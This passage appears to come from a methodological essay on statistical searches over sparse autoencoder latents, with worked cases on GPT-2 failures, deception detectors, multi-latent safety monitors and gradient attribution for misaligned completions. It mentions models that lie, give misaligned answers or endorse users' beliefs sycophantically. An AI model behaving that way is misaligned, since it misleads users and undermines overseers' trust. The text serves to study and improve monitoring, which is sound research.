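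The filter is a bigger problem for safety work. It discards 98% of the dictionary and favours latents that fire often, whereas a latent for a rare behaviour probably fires rarely. Two of the ten highest values of $W_j$ belonged to latents active on only 5% to 7% of sentences, so some of the rarer latents that passed the filter were informative. The filter doesn't bias the test, because it doesn't use the labels, but the search can't find any latent that the filter discards.

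A latent that fails the knockoff test may still carry signal for the task, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 latents carry none doesn't follow. The test checks whether a latent adds information to all the others, so a good sentiment latent may fail if another latent nearly duplicates it. A weak one may fail for lack of data. The study also uses only one random draw of the knockoffs, and another draw could select a somewhat different set of latents.

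### A Holm-corrected audit of GPT-2

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, controlled the FWER instead. They asked which latents fire differently when GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, fails a simple task. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and has to complete it with the recipient's name. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts.

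The researchers tested all 24,576 latents of an SAE at layer 8 and applied Holm's correction. They preferred it to FDR control because a person would read and interpret every significant latent. After correction, 146 latents were significant. The strongest was on average 56 times as active on failures as on successes, and its published description concerns encryption keys.

The explanation was the word "keys". Each prompt mentioned one of eight objects, and the latent barely activated unless the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned the keys, but on only 19 of the other 255. The researchers then tested whether the latent caused the failures.

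| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing the latent on the 45 "keys" prompts | Correct answers fell from three to two |
| Predicting failure from the raw activations | AUC of 0.929, against 0.927 for the top 100 latents and 0.839 for the top one |
| Repeating the search on prompts from five random seeds | The same latent came first only once |
| Leaving out the "keys" prompts | Five latents passed instead of 146 |

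Holm's method worked as intended here, because the association with failure is real. But the method guards only against chance associations, and this one came from a confounder. Shuffling failures only among prompts with the same object would have removed most of the confounding, just as shuffling among texts of similar length solved the problem with the length detector.

The drop from 146 latents to five overstates the effect of the confounder, because the smaller data set has only 19 failures. The researchers based their degrees of freedom on the smaller group, so a latent needed a t-statistic of about 6.9 to pass, up from about 5.3. The change in the top latent between seeds is less worrying than it looks, because the latents that came first on other seeds also scored high on the original prompts. Several latents probably respond to the same word.

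### When no latent passes

A search in which no latent passes may have had too little data to find one. The sample-size formula, turned around, gives the weakest link that the search could reliably have detected:

$$\theta_{\min} \approx \frac{z_{\alpha/m} + 0.84}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 65,536 latents and 400 balanced texts, $\theta_{\min}$ is 0.28. A proper report would state that a latent with a true correlation of 0.28 would have passed with 80% probability, and that weaker ones could easily have been missed. The hearing study *Multimodal Physiological Responses During Sentence Recognition at Individualized Speech-in-Noise Thresholds* lists such limits for each of its sample sizes and adds that they are "not evidence that smaller effects are absent".

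A simulation can check the figure without relying on the Gaussian formula. The researcher picks an ordinary latent, raises its activations on the positive texts until it has a chosen correlation with the labels, and repeats the whole search. The share of repetitions in which the altered latent passes is the power for that correlation.

Showing that no latent in the dictionary has a true correlation of 0.2 or more requires a different test, which rejects the hypothesis that at least one does if the best-latent score falls below $0.2 - 1.645/\sqrt{n}$. A latent with a true correlation of 0.2 or more would itself score that low at most 5% of the time, so the test needs no correction for the number of latents. Width still matters because the best score among the null latents must also fall below this threshold. With 65,536 independent null latents, it does so 80% of the time with about 945 texts,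 compared with about 800 texts to detect a latent with a true correlation of 0.2.

Even then, the claim applies only to single latents in one dictionary, on texts like those in the sample. The model might represent deception at another layer or spread it over several latents. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared lie detectors trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B with detectors trained on SAE latents and found no clear gain from the latents. Because computing power was limited, the SAE comparison used only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the result may not hold at other layers.

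### Monitors that watch several latents

Suppose a search yields $k$ latents and a company builds a monitor that raises an alarm when any of them fires above its threshold. If each does so on a share $f$ of harmless texts, independently of the others, the false-alarm rate is

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

The constructed table assumes $f = 0.1\%$ and a million texts, 100 of them harmful. More latents catch more of the harmful texts, with diminishing returns.

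| Latents watched | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 90 | 9,950 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 95,200 | 0.1% |

The first nine extra latents catch 30 more harmful texts but add about 9,000 false alarms. Feature splitting makes this problem worse for wide dictionaries, which may need ten specific latents to cover what one broad latent covers in a narrow dictionary.

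Keeping the total false-alarm rate at 0.1% with ten latents means allowing each about 0.01%, which requires higher thresholds that miss some of the harmful texts. If the latents tend to fire together, this is stricter than necessary. Setting the thresholds jointly is better, by running the whole monitor on harmless texts and counting how many raise any alarm. This takes a lot of text, because even if 30,000 harmless texts produce no alarm, the true rate could still be about 0.01%.

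A monitor can also track a latent's average activation over many prompts. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic-persona latent became more active after fine-tuning on data with 5% bad examples, even though the model's misalignment score was still zero. Tracking one latent chosen in advance requires no further search.

### Association and intervention

A researcher who wants to suppress deception needs a latent that changes the model's behaviour, and an association doesn't guarantee that. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives a mathematical reason. Let $h$ be the model's activations on a prompt, $F(h)$ an output such as the log-probability of an answer, and $\Delta(h)$ the change that an intervention makes to $h$. For small changes, the average effect is

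$$E\big[\Delta(h)^{\top}\, \nabla F(h)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ describes how the output responds to a change in each direction. Ordinary prompts only show this for directions in which their activations vary. Two models could have the same activations and outputs on every prompt and still respond differently to a change in some other direction. Any score computed from these activations and outputs would be the same for both models, so it can't determine the size of the effect, or even its sign.

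For example, two coordinates of the activations might always have the same value, while the output depends only on the second. The first would then be perfectly correlated with the output, but changing it alone would not affect the output.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals and antonyms. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. They predicted the effect of removing each latent in two ways, from a linear probe fitted to the latent's activation and from the gradient. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

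The probe's figure is below the 50% of a coin toss partly because the researchers count a prediction of zero as a disagreement. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for the many selected latents that never fire there. Its predictions were also far too large. For selected latents, a small push typically had 3% to 5% of the effect the probe implied. The gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most latents when the researchers pushed five times as far as a latent's highest observed activation.

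In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI used gradients to search directly for latents related to misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model, with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt in each pair. To estimate how much each latent contributed to an answer, they multiplied the gradient along the latent's direction by the difference between its activation and its average activation. They then ranked about two million latents by how much this estimate differed between paired answers. The top 100 included more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activation. The same was true in a second case with 148 pairs, where the model endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

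The best gradient score is still the highest among two million latents, measured on only 35 pairs. A permutation test suits this design. In each shuffle, the researcher swaps the acceptable and misaligned answers in each pair with probability one half, then records the largest difference across all latents. The 35 pairs allow $2^{35}$ rearrangements, which is more than enough for the test.

### A search in two stages

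Steering with every latent would take too much compute. Testing 2.1 million latents at 15 strengths on 44 prompts would require generating about 1.4 billion answers, while testing 100 latents would require 66,000. This suggests first screening all the latents with a lenient test that takes little compute, then using steering as a strict test of those that pass.

1. Write down the family of tests and divide the data by scenario, so that no scenario appears in both stages.
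2. Score every latent on the first part, by association and, if the aim is to intervene, by gradient. Keep a fixed number, such as the top 100, or all that pass at a lenient FDR.
3. Test the survivors on the second part with Holm's correction. The correction now covers 100 latents instead of a million.
4. Steer with or remove the latents that pass, on prompts that played no part in the screen. Give random latents with similar firing rates the same choice of strengths.
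5. Report the results for all survivors, including failures, and the weakest link that the two stages together could have found.

If the real latent among 1,048,576 has a true correlation of 0.2, a search over about 630 balanced texts has a 90% chance of ranking it in the top 100. A test on another 510 texts then has an 89% chance of confirming it, for an overall power of 80%. The total of 1,140 texts is about a fifth more than the 954 needed for a single Bonferroni test, but the second stage gives an unbiased estimate of the latent's strength and tests it on scenarios not used in the search. If positive examples are too scarce for both stages, the researcher can run a single maxT test on all of them instead. The steering experiments can then use new prompts, which need no labels in advance.
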